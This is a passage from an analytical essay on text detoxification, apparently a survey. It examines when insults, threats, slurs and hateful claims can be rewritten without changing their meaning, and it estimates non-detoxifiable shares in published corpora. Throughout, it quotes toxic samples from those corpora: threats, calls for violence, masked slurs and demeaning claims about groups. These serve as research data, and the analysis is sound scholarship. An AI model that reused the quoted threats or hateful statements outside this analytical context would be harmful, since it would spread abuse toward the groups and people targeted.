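A sentence keeps its meaning if it makes the same claim without the insult. The insult's grammatical position is a useful clue and easy to check, but it is wrong often enough that a rewriter shouldn't rely on it alone.

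Linguists also disagree about what an insult means when it is used as a predicate, which affects what a rewriter could keep. Sander attributes to Potts and the semanticist Jessica Rett the view that "Chapman is a bastard" only describes Chapman. Peter Lasersohn holds that "John is an asshole" is true in roughly the same circumstances as "John is obnoxious", but has "a stronger emotional punch". On his view, changing the word to "obnoxious" would keep the claim and lose only some force. Daniel Gutzmann holds that the main point of such a sentence is to express a negative attitude, in which case removing the contempt would leave almost nothing to keep.

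Sander argues that words like "jerk" mix description, evaluation and expression, partly because people give reasons for calling someone a jerk, usually by describing what he did. That suggests there is some descriptive content to preserve. But while "cur" has the neutral equivalent "dog", "bastard" and "jerk" have none. The nearest candidates, such as "obnoxious" and "disagreeable", are themselves negative. Sander suggests this is because words for behaviour that a community dislikes tend to acquire a negative tone over time. A narrow definition of toxicity would allow "obnoxious" as a rewrite, but a broad one might not.

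### Objections about degree

The most general objection is that sameness of meaning comes in degrees, so "impossible" is the wrong word. Annotators' decisions support this. The *ParaDetox* paper lists 33 sentences that every worker who tried failed to detoxify, but at least five of them appear in the released corpus with a rewrite, sometimes with slightly different punctuation or spacing. One is "we are country of losers and abusers", which the paper lists under toxic content. Its rewrite in the corpus describes a country "of not talented people".

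Presumably some workers skipped these sentences while others rewrote them, and those who skipped were not necessarily wrong. "Not talented" is a weak version of "losers", and the rewrite drops the accusation of abuse entirely. A worker who had to keep both accusations could reasonably have skipped the sentence. The objection therefore succeeds against an absolute label, but a label can still be useful if it comes with a standard for how much of the meaning a rewrite must keep. Annotators can then discuss and check whether a particular rewrite meets that standard.

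Another objection is that annotators give up too easily, because "stupid" can nearly always become "mistaken" or "wrong". Logacheva and colleagues illustrate their content check with the pair "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" and "Do you realize that's wrong?". The substitution works fairly well for ideas, because a stupid idea is usually a wrong one and the writer's main purpose is to reject it.

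Replacing "stupid" with "mistaken" works less well for people. Clever people are often mistaken, because being mistaken concerns one belief, while stupidity is a lasting lack of ability. One worker changed "i think you are an idiot" to "i think you are making mistake", which replaces a judgement of the person with a judgement of what they did. The substitution isn't even possible in "They simply are too stupid to do otherwise", since "too mistaken to do otherwise" makes little sense.

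"They simply don't know any better" is a better candidate for that sentence, though. It still explains these people's actions by their lack of understanding, but it drops much of the contempt and changes a lack of intelligence into a lack of knowledge, which they could fix. An annotator who allowed some loss of meaning could accept it, which would remove one of the paper's own examples from the "impossible" list. Other annotators would still find it condescending, and therefore toxic.

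A third objection is based on the purpose of detoxification. Logacheva and colleagues say they want to keep "the useful content" intact, and an insult may not be useful. Workers often seem to have followed this idea. One comment called a child an "a\*\*hole" and "an idiot" who "does not understand anything", and the rewrite says only that "this kid does not understand". Another said that something was "not a policy" and dismissed it as rubbish "for the ignorant masses". The rewrite keeps only the statement that it is not a policy.

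Keeping only the useful content is a sensible way to summarise a rude comment, but what counts as useful depends on the reader. Someone following a policy debate may have no use for the insult, while a moderator deciding whether to suspend the writer needs it more than anything else in the comment. The approach also doesn't help with a message that is only an insult. If the insult doesn't count as useful, the message still has no faithful rewrite, but now because it contains nothing the annotator wants to keep.

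The strongest objection to the rule about naming is that replacing "idiots" with "people" also loses meaning. The writer thought that those who no longer believe in national sovereignty were idiots, and the rewrite omits this. If "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" cannot be rewritten because the insult would be lost, it is unclear why the same loss is acceptable here.

An experiment that Sander discusses suggests that insults like "jerk" involve a judgement about the person as well as an attitude, so a rewrite that removes the insult may lose both. Italian speakers read a short story in which a waitress says either "Bea is a jerk" or "That jerk Bea has finished", and rated how acceptable her remark was on a five-point scale. When the story mentioned that Bea was rude to everyone, ratings rose by about 1.5 points for both versions. People seem to want grounds for the insult wherever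 it appears in the sentence. The researchers did not define "acceptable", so some participants may have been rating the waitress's manners.

Sander also reports an argument from the linguist Bart Geurts. "That bastard Schmidt is not a bastard" sounds like a contradiction, which would be hard to explain if "bastard" meant quite different things in its two positions.

A better reply is to admit that both rewrites lose some meaning and compare what remains. When "idiots" becomes "people", the writer still claims that some people have stopped believing in national sovereignty, which others can dispute or confirm. When "too stupid" is removed from the other sentence, readers learn only that some people could not do otherwise, not why. An annotator who requires a rewrite to keep the main claim but not the attitude can consistently accept the first and reject the second. An annotator who also requires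 it to keep the attitude should reject both.

### A definition with a stated tolerance

Whether a message is non-detoxifiable depends on what counts as toxic and how much of the meaning a rewrite may lose. Once both are fixed, a message *m* is non-detoxifiable at tolerance *t* if every non-toxic rewrite loses more meaning than *t* allows, that is, if loss(*m*, *r*) > *t* for every non-toxic text *r*.

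Raising *t* can shrink the set of non-detoxifiable messages but never enlarge it. When *t* is zero, the set includes nearly every message whose wording shows anger or contempt. The "as much as possible" standard in *MultiParaDetox*, from Dementieva and colleagues, sets no value for *t*.

Loss is not really a single number, because there is no obvious way to weigh a missing accusation against a missing tone of voice. In practice, a project could state its tolerance as a list of what has to survive:

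- **Strict:** the claim, the act and the attitude. Even "the police dont have time for this crap" fails if the rewrite is "The police have no time for this", because the annoyance has gone.
- **Moderate:** the claim and the act, while the attitude may fade. The sentence about the police passes, and so does "some people" for "some idiots". "They simply don't know any better" is a borderline case.
- **Loose:** any part of the content that the project considers useful. "We are country of losers and abusers" can lose its abusers.

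The moderate standard is closest to the instruction that *ParaDetox* workers received, but people can still disagree about how much a rewrite may weaken a claim before it becomes a different claim. "Obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives" is a clearer case, because any rewrite that kept the claim would still be toxic if the definition of toxicity includes contempt for a group.

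## Threats, slurs and hateful claims

Under the moderate standard, a rewrite must keep the writer's claim and act but may weaken the attitude. Threats of violence and hateful claims cannot be detoxified under this standard, because the act of threatening or the claim itself is what makes them toxic. Slurs are harder to judge because philosophers disagree about whether a slur's contempt is part of what the sentence claims.

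### Threats

Take the sentence "If you give evidence on Monday, I'll break your windows." It contains no rude word, so a program that only deletes swear words would return it unchanged. A more ambitious rewriter has several options:

| Rewrite | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "I must ask you not to give evidence on Monday, or I shall have to break your windows." | The demand, the harm and who will do it | Only the bluntness |
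| "If you give evidence on Monday, your windows may get broken." | The harm and the condition | Who will do it |
| "Please don't give evidence on Monday." | The demand | The harm |
| "I'm upset that you plan to give evidence." | Some of the feeling behind the threat | The demand and the harm |

The first rewrite is polite but still a threat. The last two are acceptable to send, but the hearer no longer learns that their windows could be broken if they refuse. Rewording a threat leaves it harmful unless the rewrite removes the threat itself.

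The second rewrite looks like a compromise because it resembles a warning. A warning describes harm that the speaker will not cause, as in "If you park there, the council will tow your car." Someone who takes the rewritten threat as a warning is misled about who is dangerous, while someone who sees through it is still being threatened, though less openly.

A veiled threat can be worse for the recipient than an open one. *Books & Papers*, a list of abstracts of the philosopher Camp's work, describes insinuation as a way of communicating risky attitudes and contents while keeping the option of denying them. "It would be a shame if something happened to your windows" is an example. The hearer is just as frightened, but the speaker can later claim to have been expressing concern. A rewriter that softened an open threat into this sentence would make the threat harder to prove.

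Some threats can be detoxified, though. "Pay me by Friday or I'll f\*\*\*ing sue you" can become "Pay me by Friday or I will sue you". The rewrite keeps the demand, the consequence and the speaker's responsibility for it. Suing someone over a debt is normal, so only the swearing was toxic. A threat has no faithful rewrite when the threatened harm itself makes the message toxic.

Detoxification corpora contain little evidence of how annotators handle threats, partly because threats are rare in the source data. In the training set for Jigsaw's 2018 toxic comment competition, fewer than 500 of about 160,000 comments are labelled "threat". Logacheva and colleagues took a third of their input sentences from Jigsaw's 2018 data, and none of the 33 sentences in their list of failures is a clear threat. The case for calling threats non-detoxifiable therefore rests mostly on what a threat is rather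 than on annotators' attempts to rewrite one.

### Wishes, calls for violence and rude orders

Several kinds of message sound like threats but are easier to detoxify than actual threats. Someone who says "I hope you fall down the stairs" wishes for harm but does not promise to cause it. Rewriting this as "I'm furious with you" keeps the anger but loses the ill will. "I hope you have a terrible day" still expresses ill will but wishes for less harm, so an annotator who allows some weakening could accept it.

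Weakening a threat in the same way would be a serious error. If "I'll break your windows" became "I'll be unfriendly to you", the hearer would prepare for the wrong thing. A wish mainly expresses the speaker's feelings, so a milder version misleads the hearer less.

In a call for violence, the writer asks other people to do the harm or says that they should. In one comment that *ParaDetox* workers declined to rewrite, the writer told politicians that they all "should be fired and then most of you should be hung". The call to fire them is an ordinary political demand, and "All of you should lose your jobs" preserves it. The call to hang them has no equally good replacement. "Most of you should be put on trial" replaces a killing with a legal process that the writer did not ask for.

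Another declined comment reads "trump should just nuke the hermit kingdom and do the world a favour". It contains no obscenity and is about public policy. The nearest acceptable version is probably "The United States should take military action against North Korea". Many people could agree with that and still be appalled by the original, so the rewrite is a different proposal.

When violent words are exaggeration, as they often are, a rewrite may lose very little. ParaDeHate, the hate speech corpus from *LLM in the Loop*, includes a post about a spectator who kept yelling "mashed potatoes" at a golf championship. The writer asked somebody to choke him and called him a slur for disabled people. The rewrite asks somebody to "please stop the person who keeps yelling". The writer almost certainly wanted the noise to end and did not expect anyone to choke the man, so the rewrite keeps the real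 request. If the writer had been standing beside him with a group of angry friends, the same words could have been a real call to violence, and the rewrite would have been a poor one.

Orders are easier to rewrite because the thing ordered may be harmless. Workers accepted "Please delete the page" as a rewrite of "delete the page and shut up", and the reader still learns what the writer wants done to the page. Adding "please" to the threat about the windows would not detoxify it, because the threatened harm remains until the rewriter deletes it.

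Detoxification can also preserve a refusal. The *ParaDetox* paper compares several programs' versions of a comment in which the writer swears at someone and then says "i wont do what you tell me". A model trained on the paper's corpus removed the swearing and kept the refusal. An older program produced "I'll do what you say", which is inoffensive but means the opposite.

Dares fall somewhere between orders and threats. In another ParaDeHate pair, a demand that someone repeat a remark "to my face" becomes "please address me directly". Both versions ask for direct contact, but only the original suggests that the other person would be afraid to do it, perhaps with good reason.

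### What a slur means

A slur's neutral counterpart is a non-derogatory word said to pick out the same group. If every slur has one, slurs look easy to detoxify. For example, "Boche" is an old insulting word for Germans, so a rewriter could change "Lessing was a Boche" to "Lessing was a German".

*Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts* (Foster, 2024) quotes the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who uses this example. Williamson holds that the two sentences are true in the same circumstances, but that the one with the slur also implies that Germans are cruel, much as "Helen is polite but honest" implies a contrast between politeness and honesty. If he is right, replacing the slur keeps the claim and removes only the implication.

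Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because people prohibit them, not because of what the words mean. Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, groups Anderson and Lepore with theorists who think that a slur and its counterpart have the same meaning. On this view, replacing "Boche" with "German" preserves the meaning completely.

Christopher Hom argued the opposite in 2008. According to Hom's *Research*, a page of abstracts of his papers, a racial epithet expresses a complex property that depends on the stereotypes and discriminatory practices of a racist institution. Roughly, a speaker who applies the word to someone claims that they deserve worse treatment because of bad qualities that come with belonging to the group. The contempt is therefore part of the claim, so a rewrite that removes it changes the claim.

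Hom and Robert May later concluded from this view that a slur applies to nobody, because nobody deserves contempt merely for belonging to a group. If they are right, "Lessing was a Boche" is false, although "Lessing was a German" is true. On their view, "No Germans are Boches" is true and morally unobjectionable, but replacing the slur with the neutral word produces "No Germans are Germans", which is false.

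Camp takes a position between these views. She argues that a speaker who uses a slur both says that someone belongs to a group and endorses a derogatory perspective on that group. Changing "Boche" to "German" would keep the statement about membership but drop the endorsement. In her view, group membership is the at-issue content by default, but context can change which of the two is more prominent, so the substitution may lose little of the message in one sentence and nearly all of it in another.

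*The Semantics of Racial Slurs* (Hedger, 2012) goes further than Hom in separating slurs from neutral words. Hedger argues that racial slurs express contempt and have no descriptive content, so many sentences containing them are neither true nor false. If he is right, replacing a slur with a neutral word would add a claim that the original did not make.

These theories lead to different verdicts on the same rewrite. An annotator who accepts Williamson's or Camp's account can pass "Lessing was a German" under the moderate standard, at least where the writer mainly wants to give Lessing's nationality. An annotator who accepts Hom's account should reject it, because the claim has changed. All of the theories allow that replacing the word removes something that offended people, but they disagree about whether doing so changes the meaning.

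### Evidence from how people use slurs

Several of Falbo's examples suggest that people who use slurs do not treat them as synonyms for neutral words. In one, a father tells his son that he doesn't care that he's gay, but wishes he weren't "such a [anti-gay slur]". If the slur simply meant "gay", the father would be saying both that he doesn't care that his son is gay and that he wishes he weren't.

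A rewriter could try "I just wish you behaved more like other men." This makes sense after the first half of the sentence and keeps the father's complaint, which seems to be about his son's manner, but it is still hurtful. It would be acceptable under a narrow definition of toxicity, but probably not under one that covers prejudice.

Foster offers a more general explanation. The phrases "chick flick" and "romantic comedy" apply to many of the same films, but each also applies to films the other doesn't. Many people called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters* a chick flick, though presumably nobody thought it was a romantic comedy. Foster argues that slurs and their supposed counterparts overlap in the same way, because users associate both words with similar stereotypes. Ordinary bigots apply a slur to some members of a group but not to others.

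In one of Foster's examples, a parent calls their daughter a slur for lesbians. The other parent objects that she is bisexual, and the first replies that the slur still applies. A rewriter that replaced the slur with "lesbian" would have made the first parent assert something false that this parent was not committed to.

Foster reports that Camp uses bets as evidence that a slur and a neutral word apply to the same people. Suppose two people bet on whether a company will hire a member of some group, and one of them uses a slur for the group. If the slur and the neutral word apply to the same people, it should be easy to say who has won. Foster replies that two people betting on how many "chick flicks" a friend had on DVD could reasonably disagree about the result. People who use a slur would likewise need to agree on what they meant by it before betting.

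Foster's examples are good evidence against automatic substitution, but they don't show that it always fails. In "A Boche sold me this watch", the writer probably means that the seller was German. It hardly matters there exactly whom the word covers, because the sentence doesn't depend on an exception.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a slur's offensiveness is part of its meaning. Antony (2026), responding to Una Stojnić and Ernie Lepore's book *Inflammatory Language*, agrees with them that slurs mean no more than what they refer to, and looks elsewhere for the source of the offence. Hom, replying to the same book, defends the view that the content of slurs is derogatory. He points out that racists have used "Monday" as a code word for a racial slur, and that an innocent Mandarin word sounds like the same slur. A rewriter that went by the sound or spelling of words would miss the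 coded use of "Monday" and wrongly alter the Mandarin word.

### Slurs with no neutral counterpart

Some slurs have no obvious replacement. Falbo reports Robin Jeshion's example of "hillbilly" and "redneck", which people use mainly for poor, uneducated people in the rural American South. "Southerner" covers too many people. "Poor, uneducated person from the rural South" is closer, but calling someone uneducated is also an insult in most conversations.

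Other slurs have too many possible neutral replacements. Jeshion mentions one that people use for Italians, Portuguese, Spaniards and others from the Mediterranean. A rewriter given only the slur would have to guess a nationality, and a wrong guess would introduce a factual error. "Someone from southern Europe" is less likely to be wrong, but it is vaguer.

Ashwell (2016), in *Gendered Slurs*, argues that words such as "sl\*t" and "sissy" have no neutral counterpart. As a substitute for "sl\*t", "woman" leaves out the reason for the insult. As Falbo explains the argument, "promiscuous woman" is not neutral either, because "promiscuous" assumes there is a proper number of sexual partners for a woman.

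The best rewrite of "She's a sl\*t" may be "She has slept with a lot of people", which keeps the factual claim and removes the explicit condemnation. But the condemnation was probably the writer's point, and the rewrite is still gossip about a woman's sex life. The writer may not even have meant the factual claim, since people also use the word for women whose sexual history they know nothing about.

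Falbo considers a reply to Ashwell in which a slur's neutral counterpart can still carry some judgement, provided that it does not offend in the same way or to the same degree as the slur. Detoxification projects use a similar standard in practice, because their rewrites need only fall below some limit of toxicity and can still express an evaluation. Whether Ashwell's cases can be detoxified then depends on where a project sets that limit.

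### Slurs in passing, as attacks and in quotation

A slur used in passing is the easiest kind to remove. In a Russian example from Dementieva and colleagues, the writer uses an obscene verb and an anti-gay slur to tell someone that something is none of their concern. The detoxified version drops the slur and replaces the verb. It keeps the main message, but the hearer no longer learns that the writer despises them.

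In a similar ParaDeHate pair, a post that greets its readers with an anti-gay slur and asks them to stop posting shout-outs and retweets is rewritten to begin "Alright everyone". "Everyone" is a better replacement than "gay people" because the writer was addressing all of their readers and had no particular belief about their sexuality.

In another pair, the writer calls the reader the same slur "if u keep those type of twitter secrets". The rewrite says that "you're not being open" if you keep them. The original doesn't accuse anyone of a lack of openness, so the model seems to have inferred that criticism from the word "secrets". Substituting "gay" would be worse, because the writer wasn't suggesting that keeping secrets on Twitter makes anyone gay. "You're pathetic if you keep those secrets" is closer to the original, but it is still an insult. No neutral word can replace the slur, because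 it expresses the writer's entire judgment of the reader.

Foster uses Jeshion's term "weaponized" for slurs used as attacks. In the example, a stranger shouts at a gay couple holding hands that they are going to hell, and ends with a slur. If "gay people" replaces the slur, the stranger is still shouting at the couple that they are going to hell. Rewriting the message as "I believe that homosexuality is a sin" turns the attack into a statement of doctrine, which many people would still find offensive. It also omits that the speaker was condemning these two people to their faces.

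The dispute about neutral counterparts makes little difference to weaponized slurs. Even if "Boche" and "German" mean exactly the same thing, shouting "Boche!" at a German tourist insults them, while shouting "German!" does not. The moderate standard requires a rewrite to keep the act of insulting, so the substitution fails under every theory.

Quoting a slur creates the opposite problem, because the writer may need the word without sharing the attitude it expresses. Replacing "Boche" with "German" in "He called me a Boche" turns a report of an insult into a report of a remark about nationality. "He used an insulting word for Germans" is much better because it keeps the accusation and loses only the exact word.

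The exact word sometimes matters. Falbo describes Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's account, in which a slur offends because the speaker chose it over a neutral word and so signalled agreement with the bigotry attached to it. A witness who must repeat a slur in court doesn't send that signal, because the witness has no choice of words. But Bolinger notes that offence may still be reasonable if the witness could have said "the N-word". Masking a slur this way is often the best rewrite for a quotation, since it identifies the word without printing it.

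Quoting a slur does not reliably make it harmless. Beaver and Stanley observe that some of a slur's effects remain inside quotation marks. Falbo mentions a Netflix communications executive who lost his job after using a slur in two meetings, at least one of them a discussion of sensitive language. A project could therefore reasonably count a quotation as toxic if it prints the slur in full, and masking the slur would detoxify the quotation with little loss.

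Reclaimed slurs need different treatment. When members of a group use a former insult as a proud name for themselves, the message is usually not toxic and needs no detoxifying. Replacing "queer" with "gay" in such a message would lose the pride and might also get the writer's identity wrong. But Antony points out that reclaimed slurs still offend when people use them as slurs. A rewriter therefore cannot determine from the word alone how it is being used.

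### Hateful claims with no rude word

The sentence "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives" has no slur to replace, because "feminists" is already the neutral name of the group. A rewriter can only change the claim about feminists or word it more politely.

A single counterexample can distinguish these two kinds of change. The original claim is that no feminist can be a good mother, which is false if even one feminist is a good mother. A rewrite that makes the same claim should also be false in that case.

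| Rewrite | Would one good feminist mother prove it wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "In my view, feminism is incompatible with being a good mother or wife." | Yes | Same claim in polite language |
| "Feminists are less likely to be good mothers or wives." | No | Weaker claim, still demeaning |
| "Feminists often put their careers before their families." | No | A different criticism |
| "My mother was a feminist, and I had an unhappy childhood." | No | An experience the writer may not have had |

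The first rewrite keeps the claim and its contempt for feminists. The others depart from the claim, and the last one, which is the least offensive, departs from it the most.

Some generalisations about groups are easier to rewrite because they contain a claim that does not depend on contempt. One sentence that *ParaDetox* workers declined to rewrite was "clearly the french are a nation of misogynists". "Misogyny is widespread in France" is a related claim that a survey could test. It no longer describes misogyny as part of the French character, and it implicates fewer people. An annotator who allowed that much weakening could accept the rewrite, which would keep a criticism worth discussing. The sentence about feminists has no equivalent rewrite, because its author would have nothing left to say if a survey found that many feminists are good mothers.

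A sentence can also contain a hateful claim without making it. One of the *ParaDetox* comments that workers could not detoxify is "youre implying, therefore, that women ought to stay away from all black men". The writer attributes the view to somebody else, apparently to object to it. The workers' reason was that the comment was not toxic, which seems right. Removing the racist idea would hide what the writer was objecting to.

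### A different task or a faithful rewrite

Dementieva and colleagues acknowledge in *MultiParaDetox* that inherently toxic messages call for a different definition of the task, and perhaps for another form of processing. They do not propose a definition, but any new one would have to drop a requirement of the current one. It could allow the claim to change, but then the output would no longer be the writer's message. It could also ask for a different kind of text, such as a neutral description of what the writer said. "The writer claims that feminists cannot be good mothers" is accurate and fairly inoffensive, but it reports the claim without making it. That would help a reader who wants to know what a comment said, but not the person who wrote it.

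*LLM in the Loop* is more ambitious. It applies the usual definition of detoxification to hate speech and aims to produce "semantically faithful, non-hateful rewrites" with a language model. It acknowledges that slurs and ideological language make faithful paraphrase especially difficult. One of its prompts tells the model to write respectful and empathetic text while preserving the speaker's "core intent", which is impossible when that intent is to demean somebody.

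In one published pair, for example, the original post says that Donald Trump called Maxine Waters, a Black member of the US Congress, "low iq" but forgot to add other insults, including a racial slur, a sexual one and the word "corrupt". The rewrite says that Trump called her IQ low but "did not include additional negative descriptors".

The rewrite keeps Trump's remark but loses the writer's own abuse of Waters. "Forgot to add" implies that the insults are true and that Trump should have used them. "Did not include" implies neither, so the rewritten sentence seems to be a comment on Trump's choice of words, and a reader could even take it as praise for his restraint.

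A better rewrite would have been "Trump said that Maxine Waters had a low IQ, and he should have added that she is corrupt." It keeps the writer's agreement with Trump and the one accusation that someone could investigate, but loses the racism and misogyny that made up most of the insult. A project with a loose tolerance could accept it as the useful part of the post. Under the moderate standard it is at best a partial success, because the post was mainly racist abuse.

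The other published pairs do not settle whether hateful claims have faithful rewrites. The corpus paper has six examples, and none makes a general claim about a group like the one about feminists. One original only complains about people who agree with everything the writer says. It is not hateful, and its rewrite is accurate. Rewrites across the whole corpus average 0.74 for content preservation, where an unchanged copy scores 1. That average combines posts of this kind with posts like the one about Waters, so it cannot show how well the model kept the meaning of a message whose only content was hatred.

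### What a looser standard can rescue

If a project's definition of toxicity covers violence and contempt, some messages cannot be rewritten faithfully. Examples are a bare threat of violence, a slur shouted at a stranger, and a flat statement that a group is inferior. No useful standard of faithfulness is loose enough to allow a rewrite, because these messages have no content besides the violence or contempt.

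Tolerance matters more when a message combines hostile content with something else. One example is "You've ignored my emails for a month. Answer today or I'll break your windows." The rewrite "You've ignored my emails for a month. Please answer today" is good under a loose standard because it keeps the complaint and the request, but it fails the moderate standard because it drops the threat. When a message uses a slur in passing, most rewrites that remove it pass the moderate standard, unless the annotator accepts Hom's view that the contempt is part of the claim. A rewrite that removes violent exaggeration also passes if the annotator is confident that the violence was exaggerated.

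If a project counts only obscene and rude words as toxic, it has no need to rewrite the threat to break someone's windows or the contemptuous claim about feminists, because neither contains such words.

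## How much toxic text receives the label

In the detoxification corpora with published counts, between 21% and 83% of the input sentences have no rewrite. The non-detoxifiable share is probably lower in most of these corpora, because some sentences lack a rewrite for other reasons. The figures also depend heavily on where each team found its toxic sentences.

### The published counts

The English figures in the table below come from Logacheva and colleagues. The rest come from Dementieva and colleagues: *MultiParaDetox* for Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish; *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* for German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese; and the overview of the 2025 competition for Japanese and Tatar. The last column is the share of input sentences that have no rewrite.

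| Language | Source text | Selection rule | Input | With a rewrite | No rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Jigsaw comments | Classifier at least 80% confident of toxicity; 5–20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) | 7,000 | 3,054 | 56% |
| English | Twitter | Same | 7,000 | 4,609 | 34% |
| English | Reddit | Same | 7,000 | 4,947 | 29% |
| English, total | All three | Same | 21,000 | 12,610 | 40% |
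| Russian | Comments from two toxicity competitions | Labelled toxic | 30,000 | 8,500 | 72% |
| Spanish | A hate speech dataset and tweets | Dataset labels; keywords for the tweets | 720 | 337 | 53% |
| Ukrainian | Tweets | Contains a listed obscene word | 2,700 | 2,122 | 21% |
| German | Social media comments, mostly political | Labelled offensive, toxic or hate speech | 3,521 | 1,103 | 69% |
| Hindi | Social media posts | Labelled profane or offensive | 2,328 | 1,007 | 57% |
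| Amharic | Tweets | Labelled offensive | 2,995 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Arabic | Datasets of abuse, hate speech and misogyny; translated Jigsaw comments | Not specified | 2,100 | 1,181 | 44% |
| Chinese | Comments on gender, race, region and sexuality | One to five toxic words, making up less than half the comment; very high toxicity score | 1,380 | 1,000 | 28% |
| Japanese | Posts on an anonymous forum | Contains a listed inappropriate word | 3,488 | 600 | 83% |
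| Tatar | Posts on the social network VKontakte | Contains a listed obscene word, or classified as angry | 1,004 | 600 | 40% |

Other corpora from 2025 and 2026 have no comparable figure:

- The Hinglish researcher took his 600 detoxifiable posts from a pool of 4,824, but did not report how many he had judged before he stopped.
- For French, the language model that filtered the data removed 28% of 12,601 toxic Reddit sentences and 32% of 1,557 toxic Jigsaw comments, but no person checked whether those sentences had a rewrite.
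- For Italian, De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *DETOXIFY-IT*, filtered their tweets by toxicity score before anyone tried to rewrite them.
- The Hebrew team produced 600 pairs and gave no count of sentences it had dropped.
- *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* adds 701 Tatar pairs, again without such a count.

The size of a released corpus can't fill these gaps. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) lists 600 test sentences for each of the competition's fifteen languages. The organisers chose that number in advance, so it is the same for Ukrainian, where most sentences got a rewrite, and for Japanese, where few did.

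### Why most of the figures are upper bounds

Most of the shares in the table are upper bounds, so the true share of non-detoxifiable messages is probably no higher and could be much lower.

Some of the remaining inputs were never toxic. Logacheva and colleagues' classifier mistook some harmless English sentences for toxic ones. It scored 0.76 on a standard accuracy measure, on which 1 means no missed toxic comments and no false alarms. The 28% figure for Chinese also includes sentences that annotators marked as neutral. Other inputs had no clear content to preserve. Many of the Russian sentences, for example, were strings of rude phrases.

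Rewrites that failed a check account for another part. In *MultiParaDetox*, Dementieva and colleagues report filtering out 65% of the Russian inputs, about 19,500 sentences, as non-detoxifiable. Of the remaining 10,500, only 8,500 have a rewrite in the corpus. Annotators presumably tried to rewrite the other 2,000 and produced nothing that passed. The same calculation gives only about 40 such sentences for Ukrainian, where the team filtered out 20% of the inputs and 21% have no rewrite. The Spanish figures are slightly inconsistent, since the team reports filtering out 54% but only 53% have no rewrite, a difference of about six sentences.

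Logacheva and colleagues charted the English sentences that workers declined to rewrite separately from those whose rewrites did not pass with enough confidence. They did not print the underlying numbers, so the 40% cannot be divided between the two groups in the same way.

Duplicates inflate the 57% share of Hindi posts without a rewrite, because the team counted 2,328 posts before removing repeated ones. It did not publish the number that remained, but if there were 100 duplicates, the share would be 55%.

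Several teams also seem to have been working towards a target number of pairs. The 2024 competition needed 1,000 pairs in each language, 400 for training and 600 for testing. The Amharic and Chinese corpora have exactly 1,000 and the Hindi corpus has 1,007. The 2025 competition needed 600 pairs for each new language, and the Japanese and Tatar teams both finished with exactly 600.

If annotators work through sentences in random order and stop at a target, such as 1,000 rewrites, the share of sentences that receive the label will be about right as long as only the sentences they judged are counted. The share will be too high if the total includes sentences that nobody reached, or if the team discarded surplus rewrites.

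The Chinese team seems to have discarded some rewrites. Subtracting 1,000 from 1,380 leaves 380 Chinese sentences without a rewrite, but the overview of the 2024 competition lists 349. The other 31 probably had rewrites that the team did not need. Using 349 would lower the Chinese share from 28% to 25%. The Amharic annotators classified all 2,995 tweets, so they probably either stopped when they reached 1,000 rewrites or removed extra ones afterwards. The 67% would be roughly correct if they stopped at 1,000, but too high if they removed extra rewrites.

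Annotators also sometimes accepted a rewrite that changed the meaning, which makes the measured share too low. Three native speakers checked 100 pairs in each of the *MultiParaDetox* languages and judged fewer than 10% inappropriate. If 10% of the Ukrainian pairs were bad, and every bad pair came from a message with no faithful rewrite, correcting the error would add 212 sentences and raise the Ukrainian share from 21% to 29%. The real correction is probably much smaller, since a pair can also fail because the annotator left in a rude word or wrote a poor rewrite of an easy sentence.

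### How many were toxic in content

No team has published the most useful number, the share of inputs that annotators declined to rewrite because removing the toxicity would change the meaning.

The Japanese team comes closest. Its annotator left 2,888 sentences without a rewrite, and Dementieva and colleagues report that most of them were "unable to detoxify" because the whole text was toxic. That is at least 1,445 sentences, or 41% of all those considered. However, a wholly toxic text may be a hateful claim or just a string of swear words, and the English project would class a string of swear words as unclear.

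The released English data should be more helpful, because anyone with the file could count the entries marked only as toxic content. But Logacheva and colleagues did not publish a total for each reason, and the examples in their paper do not show how common each one was.

If a third of the 8,390 English sentences without a rewrite lacked one because their content was toxic, non-detoxifiable messages would make up 13% of the inputs instead of 40%. If two thirds did, the share would be 27%. No published evidence supports either fraction.

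### The mismatch in the English data

Even a count by reason would be hard to convert into a share of sentences. The released dataset has 12,059 "cannot rewrite" entries, but only 8,390 of the 21,000 English inputs ended up without a rewrite.

The corpus of rewrites covers 11,939 toxic sentences in its training part and 671 in its test part, which add up to the published total of 12,610. The uncertainty is about the 12,059 entries, which could represent at least three things.

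Each entry could be a different sentence that at least one worker skipped. In that case, some sentences must be in both datasets, because the two totals, 12,059 and 12,610, together exceed the number of inputs by 3,669. This is quite possible, because one worker could skip a sentence that another rewrote, as presumably happened with at least five of the paper's 33 examples. On this reading, 57% of the inputs were skipped by at least one worker, and 40% never received an accepted rewrite.

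Alternatively, each entry could be one worker's answer. Three workers for each of 21,000 sentences would give 63,000 answers, 19% of them skips. One sentence could then account for up to three entries, so the dataset might cover as few as 4,020 different sentences.

Some entries might also come from other rounds of collection. In *parallel detoxification dataset*, Dementieva, Ustyantsev and colleagues describe rewrites of 1,108 toxic sentences from a project they published in 2021. If annotators skipped other sentences in that round, the team could have added them to the later release. But to explain the mismatch without any overlap, earlier rounds would have to supply at least 3,669 skipped sentences, more than three times the 1,108 rewritten in this one.

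More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published descriptions do not show which are. Comparing the two released datasets sentence by sentence would show how much they overlap. The comparison would need to allow for small differences in the text, because "we are country of losers and abusers" appears in the released entries with no space between "are" and "country".

Until somebody resolves this, it would be a mistake to treat 12,059 out of 21,000 as the share of non-detoxifiable English messages. The 40% figure is a safer upper bound, because it at least comes from counting each sentence once.

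### How the source changes the share

The English corpus gives the clearest evidence that the source matters. Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 sentences from each of three sources and used the same classifier, length limit, tasks and payment rule for all of them. Yet 56% of the Jigsaw sentences had no rewrite, compared with 29% of the Reddit sentences.

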